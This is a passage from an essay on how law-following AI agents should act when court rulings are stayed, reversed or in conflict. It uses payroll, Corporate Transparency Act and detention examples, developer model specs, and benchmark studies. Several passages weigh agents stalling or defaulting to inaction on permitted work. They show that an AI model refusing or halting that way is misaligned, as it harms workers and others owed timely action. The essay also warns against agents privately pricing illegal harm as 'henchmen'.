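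A pause-and-ask rule therefore needs a time limit and a default for when nobody answers. If payroll closes at seven and no manager has replied, the agent still has to pay some wage. If the agent keeps paying $18 that night, the Louisiana company spends an extra $1,600 that it may never recover from its workers. If the agent pays $16 and sets the other $2 an hour aside, the workers go without the $1,600 until someone decides. The company should choose the default when it sets up the agent, because the delay will leave either the company or its workers out of pocket.

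### Weighing the cost when no order applies

Sometimes no order binds the principal, and the only likely loss is money. A simple calculation can then help the principal decide whether to act on a ruling that a higher court may reverse. It is worth acting if:

B > p × u × L

B is the benefit of acting now, p is the chance of reversal, L is the loss that would follow, and u is the share of that loss that a reliance defence would not cover.

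Suppose a florist's purchasing agent logs in to a retailer's website to place orders. An appeals court has held, in a dispute between two other companies, that such purchases are lawful, and the losing side has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The agent would save the florist $1,500 before the case ends. The florist puts the chance of reversal at 0.4 and expects that the retailer could then claim $10,000, half of which a reliance defence would cover. The expected cost is 0.4 × 0.5 × $10,000, or $2,000, which is more than the $1,500 saving, so the florist should wait.

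The result depends heavily on u.

| Share of the loss not covered (u) | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | Act |
| 0.25 | $1,000 | Act |
| 0.375 | $1,500 | Break even |
| 0.5 | $2,000 | Wait |
| 1 | $4,000 | Wait |

The florist's lawyer may therefore help more by finding out which defences the statute allows than by predicting the Supreme Court's decision more accurately. If u might be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.5, the agent should show the florist both results and let them choose.

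The benefit also depends on the best alternative. If an employee ordering by hand could save $900 of the $1,500, the agent adds only $600, and the florist should wait even if u is 0.25. An acceptable average can also include a loss that the business could not survive. A defence certain to cover half the loss has the same expected value as one with an even chance of covering all or none of it, but with the second the florist might have to pay the full $10,000.

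The calculation counts only what the florist would have to pay, so it leaves out harm to people who cannot sue or would not bother to. An agent that used it to estimate the cost of conduct it already believed to be illegal would be acting as an AI henchman. The agent should therefore use it only if the law now in force, fairly read, allows the conduct and the doubt is whether it will continue to do so.

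Many people would bar the calculation where someone's liberty or safety is at stake. Suppose a recent ruling in another prisoner's case suggests that a man is due for release, but the state has appealed. The jail's AI agent estimates a 0.4 chance that holding him for another 30 days is unlawful. The state pays $100 for each day of wrongful detention and has no reliance defence, so the expected cost of holding him is 0.4 × 1 × $3,000, or $1,200. If releasing him now and having to find him again later would cost $1,500, keeping him in jail is cheaper under the formula. This is because the state pays little for wrongful detention, and the man who would lose a month of his life has no say in the decision.

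Criminal liability raises a different objection. *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), by the legal scholar Robert Cooter, distinguishes a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which they face for doing something forbidden. Treating a possible prison sentence as a price ignores the legislature's intent to forbid the conduct. The principal also cannot transfer a prison sentence to an insurer, and the reliance defences are too uncertain for anyone to estimate u with much confidence.

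I think a complete bar is right for an agent acting alone, though a hospital or a regulator may still have to compare risks when every available choice endangers someone. One argument against the bar is that governments routinely put a price on safety. The US Department of Transportation, for example, values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it decides which safety measures are worth their cost. But officials set that figure publicly and apply it to small risks spread over many people. An agent making the calculation for its own principal would be pricing somebody else's safety in private.

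### Using the four rules together

These rules work better in combination than alone. If an order binds the principal, the agent should obey it, even if it expects the order to be reversed on appeal. If an order only gives permission, the agent can rely on it to take steps that can be undone or whose risk the principal has accepted. If no order applies, the agent should follow the statute and binding precedent, and choose the stricter reading if doing so adds little burden and breaches no duty to anyone else.

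Forecasts then help the principal prepare for a reversal and decide whether a permission is worth using. The agent should pause before an irreversible step, or when it cannot tell what an order means, but only for as long as the deadline allows.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version lists avoiding violations of the law among its "root" rules, which neither developers nor users can override. If two root rules conflict, the model should "default to inaction". Inaction would be sensible for the demolition of the theatre, but it would harm the student waiting for food aid.

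OpenAI also ranks instructions by who gives them, with its own rules first, then those of developers, then those of users. Text from a web page or software tool has no authority unless a higher instruction gives it some. A court order would normally reach the payroll agent as text of this kind, so the agent should treat it as evidence of what the law requires and obey it because of the root rule against breaking the law. This helps protect against forged court orders, which anyone can put on a website.

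The agent cannot use the ranking to decide which of two courts to follow. When two instructions have the same rank, the later one replaces the earlier one. An agent that applied this rule to court rulings would make mistakes, because a new decision from a trial judge in Oregon does not replace last year's decision from a trial judge in Louisiana.

OpenAI updated the document on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version has explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, and it moves the control of side effects to the user level. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the description of the root rules now puts more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws". For the payroll agent, however, the difficulty is finding out which law applies that evening.

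In a more relevant passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI wrote this about users, developers and itself, but the same reasoning is a good argument against the forecast rule, since a predicted reversal is not yet a reversal. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

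Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on character and judgement than on rules, as thezvi observes. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to behave as a conscientious professional would, which includes following relevant laws and policies. It also asks Claude, on long tasks, to look for ways to put questions to a human or keep its choices reversible while it continues working. This is close to the pause-and-ask rule, with some allowance for the drawbacks of waiting. But Claude must still judge what such a professional would do about a ruling that a higher court has suspended.

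In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, but had not yet used it in training. According to the magazine *THE Journal*, Microsoft ranks human control above finishing a task and wants a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This would discourage the payroll agent from choosing a convenient reading of a stay. But the agent would still need to know which wage to pay, because the company would break payday laws if the agent stopped paying wages until the courts finished.

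In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey work on designing AI systems around legal rules and methods. They accept that law is often ambiguous, inconsistent and contested, but point out that any instructions in ordinary language have this problem, including those that AI companies write. Legal systems at least offer partial solutions through precedent, established methods of interpretation and "secondary rules", Hart's term for rules about making and changing other rules.

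The procedures for stays and appeals are secondary rules of this kind, and they make the current-order rule workable. Precedent and interpretation help less with a disputed ruling, because they mainly guide the judge who will decide the case. Someone who has to act before the decision may find good legal arguments on both sides.

When laws differ between places, Kolt and colleagues treat the choice of which law a system follows as a design decision. A developer could align the system with the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, or where its developer, deployer or user is located. The servers' location would be a bad choice for the payroll agent, because moving the software to a computer in Oregon would not change what a warehouse worker in Louisiana is owed. Kolt and colleagues also suggest giving systems regularly updated legal databases for each jurisdiction, and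 testing whether the systems can work out which jurisdiction's law applies.

Clearer instructions might make agents more consistent. A study by He and colleagues tested two methods on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. One rewrote ambiguous rules, and the other told the models how to interpret them. Both made a panel of models agree more often on whether a response complied with a rule. A developer could probably use the same methods to write a clear rule about stays. But agents working from an order that a court had already suspended could still all agree on a wrong answer.

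*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) makes a more basic criticism, that the law-following proposal treats law as a stable stand-in for society's values and overlooks conflicts between legal regimes. This is only partly right for the disputes described here. A Louisiana judge has to follow the Fifth Circuit even if the Ninth Circuit disagrees, so an agent there usually has a legal answer for now. But if the firm had a warehouse in Colorado, where the Tenth Circuit had not ruled on the wage rule, neither circuit's opinion would bind judges there. The rule would still be in force, and paying $18 would be the safe choice. If the two circuits disagreed instead about whether an employer must give a union its workers' home addresses, the agent would have no safe choice in Colorado. Someone at the firm would have to decide whether to risk a lawsuit from the union or from the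 workers.

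## What changes when many agents act on the same ruling

The payroll agent has so far worked for a handful of employers, but a provider might run copies of it for thousands. In their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask readers to imagine that a single district judge could change how every law-following agent interprets the law. They argue that even if all judges act in good faith, such a system would amplify one judge's unusual legal philosophy, and a mistaken ruling would do more harm than it does now. They also expect the pressure on judges to grow as agents do more important work.

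### How one ruling could spread

People respond to court rulings slowly and unevenly. One manager hears from a lawyer the next day, another reads about the ruling in a trade newsletter a month later, and a third waits for the appeal. Agents that check the docket every few minutes could all respond the same evening.

Suppose the Louisiana court vacates the $18 wage rule for everyone on Monday, and the appeals court suspends that decision on Thursday. The same payroll agent serves 5,000 employers, each with 100 seasonal workers on eight-hour shifts, and all of the employers have asked it to pay the lowest lawful wage. If every copy of the agent pays $16 from Monday to Wednesday, the workers receive $24 million less than they would have under the rule. If human managers ran the payrolls and only one in ten cut wages that quickly, the workers would receive $2.4 million less.

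Speed also helps when a ruling is reversed. The agents would all return to $18 on Thursday, while some human managers might go on paying $16 for weeks. When money can make up for the harm, fast agents may do no more harm overall than slow people. They are more dangerous when the harm is irreparable, for example if a court strikes down protections for old buildings and many owners' agents order demolitions before the appeals court can act.

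A shared misreading could spread in the same way. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects developers to build most agents on a few base models, so agents that look different would make correlated decisions. Kolt is mainly concerned with agents that write or interpret law for courts and governments, but the concern applies equally to payroll. If a shared model mistook an injunction protecting one company for a vacatur, 5,000 employers would underpay their workers on the same night. Human managers also make mistakes, but they make different ones, and a manager who sees competitors still paying $18 has a reason to check.

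Most rulings should not spread this far, because after *CASA* an injunction usually protects only the parties. A ruling has wider effects when it vacates a regulation, protects a nationwide class or binds the developer of a widely used agent. For example, if the order against Perplexity had taken effect, it would have stopped Comet from shopping on Amazon for all its users at once.

### The reward for choosing a friendly court

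Plaintiffs already look for sympathetic judges. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *District Court Reform* (2024) counted 78 nationwide injunctions against the first Trump administration and the Biden administration through 2023. Judges appointed by a president of the other party issued 73 of them. In the first 100 days of Trump's second term, 16 of 25 nationwide injunctions came from the district courts in Maryland, Massachusetts and Washington, D.C., according to a Lawfare article. These figures do not show that the judges were wrong, since presidents may also have broken the law more often.

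Plaintiffs who can sue in several places need only one win to block a rule nationwide. At least four judges declined to issue a nationwide injunction against President Biden's vaccine requirement for federal contractors, but a judge in Georgia issued one in December 2021. In August 2022, an appeals court limited that injunction to the parties in the lawsuit. If five judges each have a 20 per cent chance of blocking a rule and decide independently, the chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

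Agents would make that one win more valuable. A company that wants lower wages across its industry now has to wait for competitors to hear about a ruling and decide whether to trust it. If their agents responded at once, the company could lower wages across the industry for a few days, even with a ruling sure to be reversed.

### A panel drawn from around the country

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should be the first to decide any dispute about the law governing law-following agents. They do not specify the panel's size but point to the three-judge panels that hear certain election cases.

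Suppose again that one judge in five would block a rule. If at least two of three randomly chosen judges have to agree, the chance of blocking it is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10 per cent. The plaintiff also can't pick a judge who is almost certain to agree. But if plaintiffs could bring the case before five separate panels, the chance of at least one win would rise to about 42 per cent. Congress would therefore have to combine similar cases. *District Court Reform* describes a proposal by Adam White in which everyone has to file within a set period and a lottery then picks one court for all the cases.

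A panel of judges protects against unusual views but not against common mistakes. If 60 per cent of judges misread a statute, a majority of a random three-judge panel will misread it about 65 per cent of the time.

Congress has tried three-judge panels before. In 1910, after single federal judges had blocked popular state laws, it required them for many injunctions against state statutes. One senator predicted that people "would rest easy" under a decision by three judges. Congress extended the system to constitutional challenges to federal statutes in 1937, then abolished most of it in 1976. The panels took up a lot of judges' time, and the Supreme Court had to decide the direct appeals. Congress kept panels for redistricting and some voting cases, where it thought public acceptance was especially important.

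Today's panels are less random than the one O'Keefe and colleagues propose. They usually consist of one appeals judge and two district judges, as The Washington Times (2025) explains, and the circuit's chief judge chooses the two who join the judge already assigned. Recent proposals differ mainly in how widely they would draw the judges. Fix the Court's *Crafting a Proposal to Curb Nationwide Injunctions* (2025) would draw all three from the district where the plaintiff sued. This would do little to prevent forum shopping in a district like Massachusetts, where Democratic presidents appointed every active judge. Gregg Costa, then a Fifth Circuit judge, suggested on the Harvard Law Review's blog (2018) that a lottery should first pick the circuit. A bill from Representative Sean Casten went further, requiring thirteen judges from several circuits and nine votes to strike down a policy.

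Assembling judges from different states takes time, and some plaintiffs cannot wait. The current statute lets a single judge issue a temporary restraining order until the panel hears the case. That would bring back the original problem, because thousands of agents can act within a few days. Bloomberg Law's *It's Time to Enact a 3-Judge Court Law for National Injunctions* offers a better stopgap, letting a single judge protect only the named plaintiff. Costa expected a panel to save time later, because appeals would go straight to the Supreme Court.

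The limits on who is bound by a judgment are harder to overcome. A panel's judgment, like any trial court's, would bind only the parties, and its opinion would not be binding precedent. Congress could give the panel more influence by shielding from liability anyone who follows its rulings in good faith, as the Truth in Lending Act does for lenders who follow their regulator. Agents everywhere would then have a reason to follow the panel even though its judgment did not bind their principals.

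The panel might also never hear the cases that matter most. The payroll dispute is a wage case between a company and the Labor Department that has nothing to do with AI, yet 5,000 agents would act on the result. To cover such disputes, Congress would have to send the panel almost any case about a federal rule, a far heavier workload than the one that led Congress to abandon panels in 1976. The proposal makes more sense for a small group of cases, such as disputes over statutes written for AI agents and requests for orders against developers with many users. For ordinary rulings, a provider could do more by having a lawyer check the agent's reading before all its customers' agents act on it.

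### Whether law needs some disobedience

Even if every agent read every ruling correctly, perfect obedience could cause a different problem. *The right to break the law* (Custers, 2023) argues that legal systems need some rule-breaking to develop. It focuses on technology that detects every violation or prevents violations altogether, such as software that stops a drone from flying near an airport. If nobody can break a rule, officials and judges may not notice that it has become unfair.

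Custers compares this to evolution, in which species with more genetic variation are better able to survive environmental change. In law, the variation comes from disobedience, incomplete enforcement and judges' discretion. For example, many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and some later repealed them. Schneier on Security's *The Value of Breaking the Law* gives the example of Minnesota, which legalised same-sex marriage in 2013 but had a sodomy law that effectively made gay relationships illegal until 2001. If the police had caught every offender, few people would have known the couples whose lives changed public opinion.

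The analogy has limits. Custers accepts that evolution does not always bring improvement and that most deviations from rules do no good. Secret violations by companies teach courts very little. If 5,000 payroll agents quietly paid $16 while the law required $18, no judge would have a case to decide until someone found out. Custers would let enforcement officers depart from a rule if they explain why, but rejects a right to break the law as a contradiction in terms.

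Unlike the technology that worries Custers, a law-following agent leaves people free to do what it refuses to do. But this freedom will shrink as people rely on agents for more of their work. According to Lawfare's report on the 2025 workshop, automatic compliance could give force to rules that legislators never expected anyone to apply strictly. The report concludes that agents should probably not obey "perfectly", at least for many laws. That may be sensible for trivial rules, but a company should not be able to use it as an excuse for underpaying workers.

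Agents could also reduce percolation, in which several lower courts consider an issue before the Supreme Court decides it. The Court relied on the benefit of percolation in *Mendoza*. After the Georgia judge blocked the vaccine requirement for contractors, at least seven other district courts dismissed or paused challenges to it without deciding whether it was lawful. The injunction already protected the plaintiffs, so they had no injury for the courts to remedy. If agents all adopted the first ruling on a question, they could have a similar effect, because fewer people would act in ways that lead to new lawsuits.

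Agents can follow their own region's precedent instead of the newest opinion from any court. This breaks no rules and leaves room for courts to disagree.

### Testing a rule without breaking it

People have much less need to disobey a rule if they can challenge it in court first. American law lets them sue officials to block enforcement, or ask for a declaratory judgment, which states the parties' rights without ordering anyone to act. In *MedImmune v. Genentech* (2007), the Supreme Court let a drug company keep paying royalties on a patent while it sought a declaration that it owed none. The Louisiana company could likewise keep paying $18 while it challenged the wage rule, so its agent would never have to break the law.

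The plaintiff usually has to show a real threat of enforcement. In *Steffel v. Thompson* (1974), police in Georgia had threatened to arrest two men handing out leaflets against the Vietnam War at a shopping centre. One left, and the police arrested the other. The Supreme Court allowed the man who had left to seek a declaration, and it treated his companion's arrest as evidence that the threat was real. His companion's refusal to obey therefore made his own lawful challenge easier to bring.

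Laws that officials rarely enforce are difficult to challenge in court. Connecticut banned the use of contraceptives in 1879 but hardly ever prosecuted anyone. When married couples and a doctor challenged the ban, the Supreme Court refused to decide the case in *Poe v. Ullman* (1961) because prosecution seemed so unlikely. Estelle Griswold and Dr Lee Buxton then opened a birth control clinic in New Haven, and the state prosecuted them and fined each of them $100. Their convictions gave the Court an actual prosecution to review, and it struck down the ban in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965). An agent that refused to book the clinic's patients would have obeyed the law but hindered the only challenge that worked.

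Early lawsuits are unavailable in some other situations. Federal statutes generally prevent taxpayers from suing to block a tax in advance, so taxpayers have to contest the bill in the Tax Court or pay it and claim a refund. Federal judges usually will not interfere once a state has begun a prosecution. The Texas abortion law S.B. 8 left clinics with almost no official to sue because private citizens enforced it. In December 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court let the clinics' lawsuit continue only against licensing officials, and three months later the Texas Supreme Court held that those officials could not enforce the law either.

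Many people also cannot afford a lawsuit. An agent can help by drafting the complaint, or by finding a trade association or union that might sue for its members. It can also record cases in which obeying a rule led to a bad result. If 5,000 payroll agents each reported that a rule had delayed workers' pay, the regulator would get some of the information that Custers fears would be lost. Such reports would put much less pressure on officials than the Birmingham marches did. People should therefore still be able to decide to break a law openly and accept the punishment, even if their agents will not make that decision for them.

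### When the government runs the agents

A single reading of the law can also spread from the top of the executive branch. On 18 February 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General "controlling on all employees" in their official duties. Employees may not present a conflicting interpretation as the position of the United States without authorisation. The Democratic Party challenged the order because it feared the White House would use it to control the Federal Election Commission. A judge dismissed the case in June 2025, finding no concrete sign that this was about to happen.

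An AI agent is not an employee, so the order does not literally apply to it. But the employees who set up and supervise the agent have to follow the order, and they would probably tell the agent to do the same. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the agent to refuse such an interpretation.

The answer depends partly on whether a court has issued a judgment against the agency or only set an unfavourable precedent. A judgment decides a dispute between its parties, and the executive branch must obey it even if the Attorney General thinks the judge misread the law. Presidents have claimed more freedom to decline to apply a court's reasoning to other cases. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens. Abraham Lincoln accepted that the judgment settled Scott's case but would not treat it as a rule for the whole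 government. In 1862 his Attorney General, Edward Bates, advised that a free Black man born in the United States was a citizen and could command an American ship.

Suppose the Labor Department uses an agent to enforce the $18 wage rule. The Fifth Circuit has held the rule unlawful in a final judgment for the Louisiana company, no other appeals court has ruled on it, and the Attorney General still considers it valid.

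| Employer | What the court's decision does | What the department's agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The Louisiana company that won | Binds the department by a judgment | Leave the company alone, whatever the Attorney General's opinion |
| Another employer in Louisiana | Sets a precedent that local federal judges must follow | Refer the case to an official, because the department would probably lose in court |
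| An employer in Oregon | Sets no binding precedent there | Enforce the rule |

Congress could require agents to follow the first row without taking much power from the President, who has no accepted authority to override a final judgment. The second row is harder, because a statute that made agents reject the Attorney General's view of a precedent would put a machine's reading of the law above that of the official the President chose to interpret it.

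Human staff make it harder to carry out a doubtful interpretation. If the department has 1,000 investigators, some will object, ask for the instruction in writing or resign. Federal law also protects employees who refuse an order that would require them to break the law. Copies of a single agent would all change course after one instruction. Congress could restore some of that resistance by requiring an agent to stop when it finds an official interpretation clearly contrary to binding precedent, and to continue only after a named official has signed the instruction. The President's interpretation could still prevail, but a person would have to take responsibility for applying it.

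## Tracking a case and changing course: the Corporate Transparency Act example

An agent with a sensible rule of conduct will still make mistakes if its information about a ruling is out of date. The litigation over the Corporate Transparency Act shows how quickly a ruling's status can change. Congress passed the Act in 2021 to make it harder for criminals to hide money behind shell companies. It requires many companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department, who owns or controls them. Each report includes each owner's date of birth, home address and an image of an identity document.

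The duty covered nearly 33 million companies when it took effect in 2024, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. Companies formed before that year had until 1 January 2025 to file. Between 3 December 2024 and 26 March 2025, courts and the Treasury lifted the duty for ordinary US companies three times and restored it twice.

### From the first injunction to the exemption

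On 3 December 2024 a federal judge in Sherman, Texas, issued a nationwide preliminary injunction in *Texas Top Cop Shop, Inc. v. Garland*. It stopped the government from enforcing the Act and suspended the filing deadlines. On 17 December the judge refused to stay the injunction, but on 23 December a Fifth Circuit panel that handles urgent requests stayed it. FinCEN responded by moving the 1 January deadline to 13 January, according to Dvoretzky, Rider-Longmaid and colleagues in *Fifth Circuit Merits Panel Vacates Motions Panel’s Stay of Nationwide Injunction*.

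Three days later, the case had passed to the Fifth Circuit judges who would decide the appeal itself. They cancelled the stay, so the injunction applied again from 26 December (*Texas Top Cop Shop, Inc. v. Garland*, 2024). They said only that they wanted to preserve the "constitutional status quo" while they considered the arguments. They did not find that the earlier panel had misread the law.

The government asked the Supreme Court for a stay on 31 December. Before the Court ruled, a judge in Tyler, Texas, issued another order on 7 January 2025, in *Smith v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*, that protected the plaintiffs from enforcement of the Act and suspended the reporting rule for everyone. The Supreme Court stayed the *Top Cop Shop* injunction on 23 January, but *Smith* was a separate case, so companies still did not have to file. On 18 February the *Smith* judge stayed his order too.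 No nationwide order now blocked the rule, and FinCEN gave most companies until 21 March to file.

On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or US companies. From 26 March, an interim rule exempted all companies formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, but not about their American owners. FinCEN gave these dates when it published the exemption in *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025).

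### What the agent should record

The agent needs a separate entry for each order that affects a rule. On the evening of 23 January 2025, its record for the ownership-reporting rule might have looked like this.

| | *Texas Top Cop Shop* | *Smith* |
|---|---|---|
| Court and docket number | Eastern District of Texas, 4:24-cv-478; Fifth Circuit, 24-40792 | Eastern District of Texas, 6:24-cv-336 |
| Order | Preliminary injunction | Preliminary injunction and suspension of the rule |
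| Time of effect | 3 December, with a break from 23 to 26 December | 7 January |
| People covered | All reporting companies | Plaintiffs (the Act); all reporting companies (the rule) |
| Stay status | Stayed by the Supreme Court on 23 January | Not stayed |
| Next date | Fifth Circuit argument, 25 March | None yet; watch for an appeal |
| Source and last check | Supreme Court order, 6 p.m. | District court docket, 6 p.m. |

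A company had to file only if no court order in force excused it. An agent that followed only *Top Cop Shop* would have seen the Supreme Court's stay and started submitting reports. But companies still did not have to file because of *Smith*, as FinCEN explained on its website, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Despite Supreme Court’s Action on Texas Top Cop Shop, Inc*. The agent should therefore search for every other case about the same rule whenever one case changes.

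A separate court order may also protect some clients. Since March 2024, an order from a court in Alabama had stopped FinCEN from enforcing the Act against the parties to that case, including an association of small businesses. The record has to link such an order to the clients it covers.

A docket number identifies a case more reliably than its name. The case from Sherman began as *Texas Top Cop Shop v. Garland*, reached the Supreme Court as *McHenry v. Texas Top Cop Shop*, and appears in FinCEN's March notice as *Texas Top Cop Shop v. Bondi*, because the Attorney General kept changing. FinCEN also cites the trial judge's opinion of 3 December, while the Fifth Circuit cites a version dated 5 December. An agent that treated the two versions as separate injunctions might think one was still in force after the Supreme Court had stayed the other.

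When an order's status changes, the agent should add a line to the record and keep the old one. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper about legal search systems, suggests treating a binding court decision as a dated event that changes how a provision operates but not its text. With this history, the agent can work out years later whether a company was late on a particular day. Each line should give the time the order took effect and the time the agent found it. If a court lifted a stay at five o'clock and the agent noticed at nine, the gap would explain any report the agent submitted in between.

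The agent also has to be careful about what an empty field means. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested how models use an incomplete record. They took 48 internet technical standards that newer standards had replaced and asked four models to check answers that cited the old ones. The models could see the titles, dates and summaries of both the old standard and its replacement. In some runs they also saw a line from a record of replacements, but the researchers had deleted half of the entries, so the record listed 24 of the old standards as still in force.

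| Model | Errors caught from the documents alone | Errors caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma. It also brought back false alarms about old standards that newer ones had amended but not replaced.

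Shah and colleagues did not test court rulings, but an agent's record of stays could mislead it in the same way. "No stay" might mean the agent read the docket at six o'clock and found none, or that it never looked. The agent should record which of these happened. It should also reread the order and the docket before any step it cannot undo.

### Where to look for changes

An agent can learn about a change from a court's docket, an agency's website, a citator or the news. A citator is a commercial service, such as Shepard's or KeyCite, whose editors label how later decisions have treated an earlier one.

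| Source | Typical speed | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court docket | Usually the same day | Finding out whether an order is in force and what it requires | Can lag behind spoken orders and omit sealed ones |
| Agency notice | Same day to three days in the FinCEN cases | Learning about new deadlines and promises not to penalise | The agency is often a party to the dispute |
| Citator | Varies, because editors have to read each decision | Checking whether an opinion is still good precedent | Missing or wrong labels |
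| News and law-firm alerts | Minutes to days | Learning that something has happened | Mistakes about who is covered and for how long |

The docket is the best of these for deciding whether an order applies, but it can lag behind what a judge says in court. In the deportation flights case, Judge Boasberg gave a spoken order 40 minutes before the written one. Federal courts also charge for most documents on their dockets, and free collections have gaps. For *Validate Your Authority* (2026), Demir and Canbaz searched CourtListener, a free archive, for the later decision in each of 329 pairs of cases and could retrieve the full text of only 239.

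FinCEN posted its first alert two days after the December injunction, according to Mondaq's *Update FinCEN Alerts That CTA Reporting Is Voluntary*. Holland & Knight's *Developments in the Texas Top Cop Shop Case Impact Corporate Transparency Act* dates the notice on the bureau's ownership webpage to 6 December, a day later. FinCEN then responded faster, announcing new deadlines immediately after the stay of 23 December and withdrawing them the day after the Fifth Circuit cancelled that stay.

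An agency's notice can also contain an assurance about enforcement, which a docket cannot. In its first alert, FinCEN promised that companies would "not be subject to liability" for failing to file while the injunction lasted, as NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society, reported. A company that relied on this could point to a written statement from the bureau responsible for penalising it. But an agency may describe a ruling in its own favour, so the agent should compare the notice with the order.

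Citators help less with a fast-moving dispute because they mainly show whether later courts have rejected a decision's reasoning. Demir and Canbaz cite two studies, from 2000 and 2018, that found the main citators missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments. News reports can alert the agent to a development, but it should not act on them, as the Perplexity case showed. If the docket is unavailable, the agent can postpone any irreversible action until it has read the order or a deadline forces a decision.

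### Tests of language models on changed law

A model that recognises an overruled decision could catch some errors in the record. This is fairly easy for models when the evidence is in a single sentence. In *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025), models trained on 2,000 labelled sentences from court opinions did very well at deciding whether new sentences overruled earlier law.

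Whole opinions are harder for models. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one. They gave five models the full text of the later decision and asked which case or cases it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 73% of the time, GPT-5 71% and Qwen3 only 2%.

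The researchers also gave the models the names of both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. GPT-5 was right 75% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 42%, mainly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" 55 times, and for an agent that can ask a lawyer, answering "unknown" is better than being confidently wrong. GPT-5 did much better at naming overruled cases in decisions since 1954 (82%) than in those before 1882 (35%), so it would probably do better on current litigation than its average suggests.

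Later decisions often weaken a precedent without overruling it. Demir and Canbaz gave models the paragraphs in which a later court discussed an earlier case, and asked for a label such as "criticised" or "overruled". Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with five broad labels (79%), and GPT-5-mini scored highest with the more detailed labels (68%). Gemini identified only 21 of the 30 precedents that had lost their force, so an agent relying on it would have treated the other nine as usable law.

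A model cannot take account of a new order it has never seen, however well it reads, and people use models for months or years after their training data ends. A model whose data ended on 24 December 2024 would have learned that companies had to file by 13 January, which stopped being true on 26 December. Data that continued until the spring would have contained official notices that filing under the same rule was voluntary, then compulsory, then voluntary again, sometimes only days apart.

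Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) measured this problem in *Asking For An Old Friend* with 115 questions about German statutes that changed after the models' training data ended. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection needed a handwritten signature before 1 January 2025, but an email is now enough. A model trained only on the old rule will answer that the objection is invalid.

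| What the model could use | ChatGPT-5.1, correct outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 40% | 24% |
| Web search | 47% | 63% |
| Statutes filtered by date | 83% | 83–87% |

The scores from memory are worse than they look, because many questions had only two possible answers. Neither model gave fully correct reasoning from memory on any question, and ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer. The best-performing system took the date from the question and searched only the statutes in force on that date. An agent can use its record of court orders to filter by date in the same way.

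An agent sometimes needs an old version of the law, for example to decide whether a company missed a filing deadline last year. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on Chinese civil judgments issued after the new Civil Code took effect in 2021, including some in disputes still governed by the older statutes. At their strongest reasoning settings, all nine models scored above 70% when the new code applied and below 25% when the old law did. The models had learned the rules about which version applies but often did not use them. A short hint about timing raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%.

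Models also do better when they only have to check a date. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 whether a given version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given day, and it was right 91% of the time in its thinking mode. When it had to name the version in force, it was right only 59% of the time. The agent should therefore retrieve the possible orders first and then ask the model whether each one is in force on the relevant date.

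Search solves only part of the problem. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai benchmark, models lost 0.79 points on the bar's grading scale when the law had been repealed and 0.25 when it had been amended. A tool for searching the law in force recovered 0.47 points of the first loss and 0.11 of the second, but only for models that used it.

Developers have since replaced several of the models in these tests, and the newer ones are probably better at reading opinions. But their training data still cannot include an order that a court issued this afternoon. Most of these tests also use statutes or final decisions, so the scores do not show how well a model would track an injunction that judges suspend and revive within a week.

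### What to do when the status changes

Suppose an agent files ownership reports for 1,000 US companies. All of them existed before 2024, and none has taken part in a lawsuit over the Act. The agent submits reports twelve days before they are due, to leave time for corrections. FinCEN has moved the deadline to 13 January, so on the evening of 26 December 2024 the agent has all 1,000 reports queued for 1 January. It then finds the Fifth Circuit's order cancelling the stay.

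The agent should first stop the queue, because it cannot recall a report once FinCEN has it, and a short delay does no harm when the deadline is more than two weeks away. It should also stop any related task it has given to other software, such as emails warning owners to send their passports by Friday.

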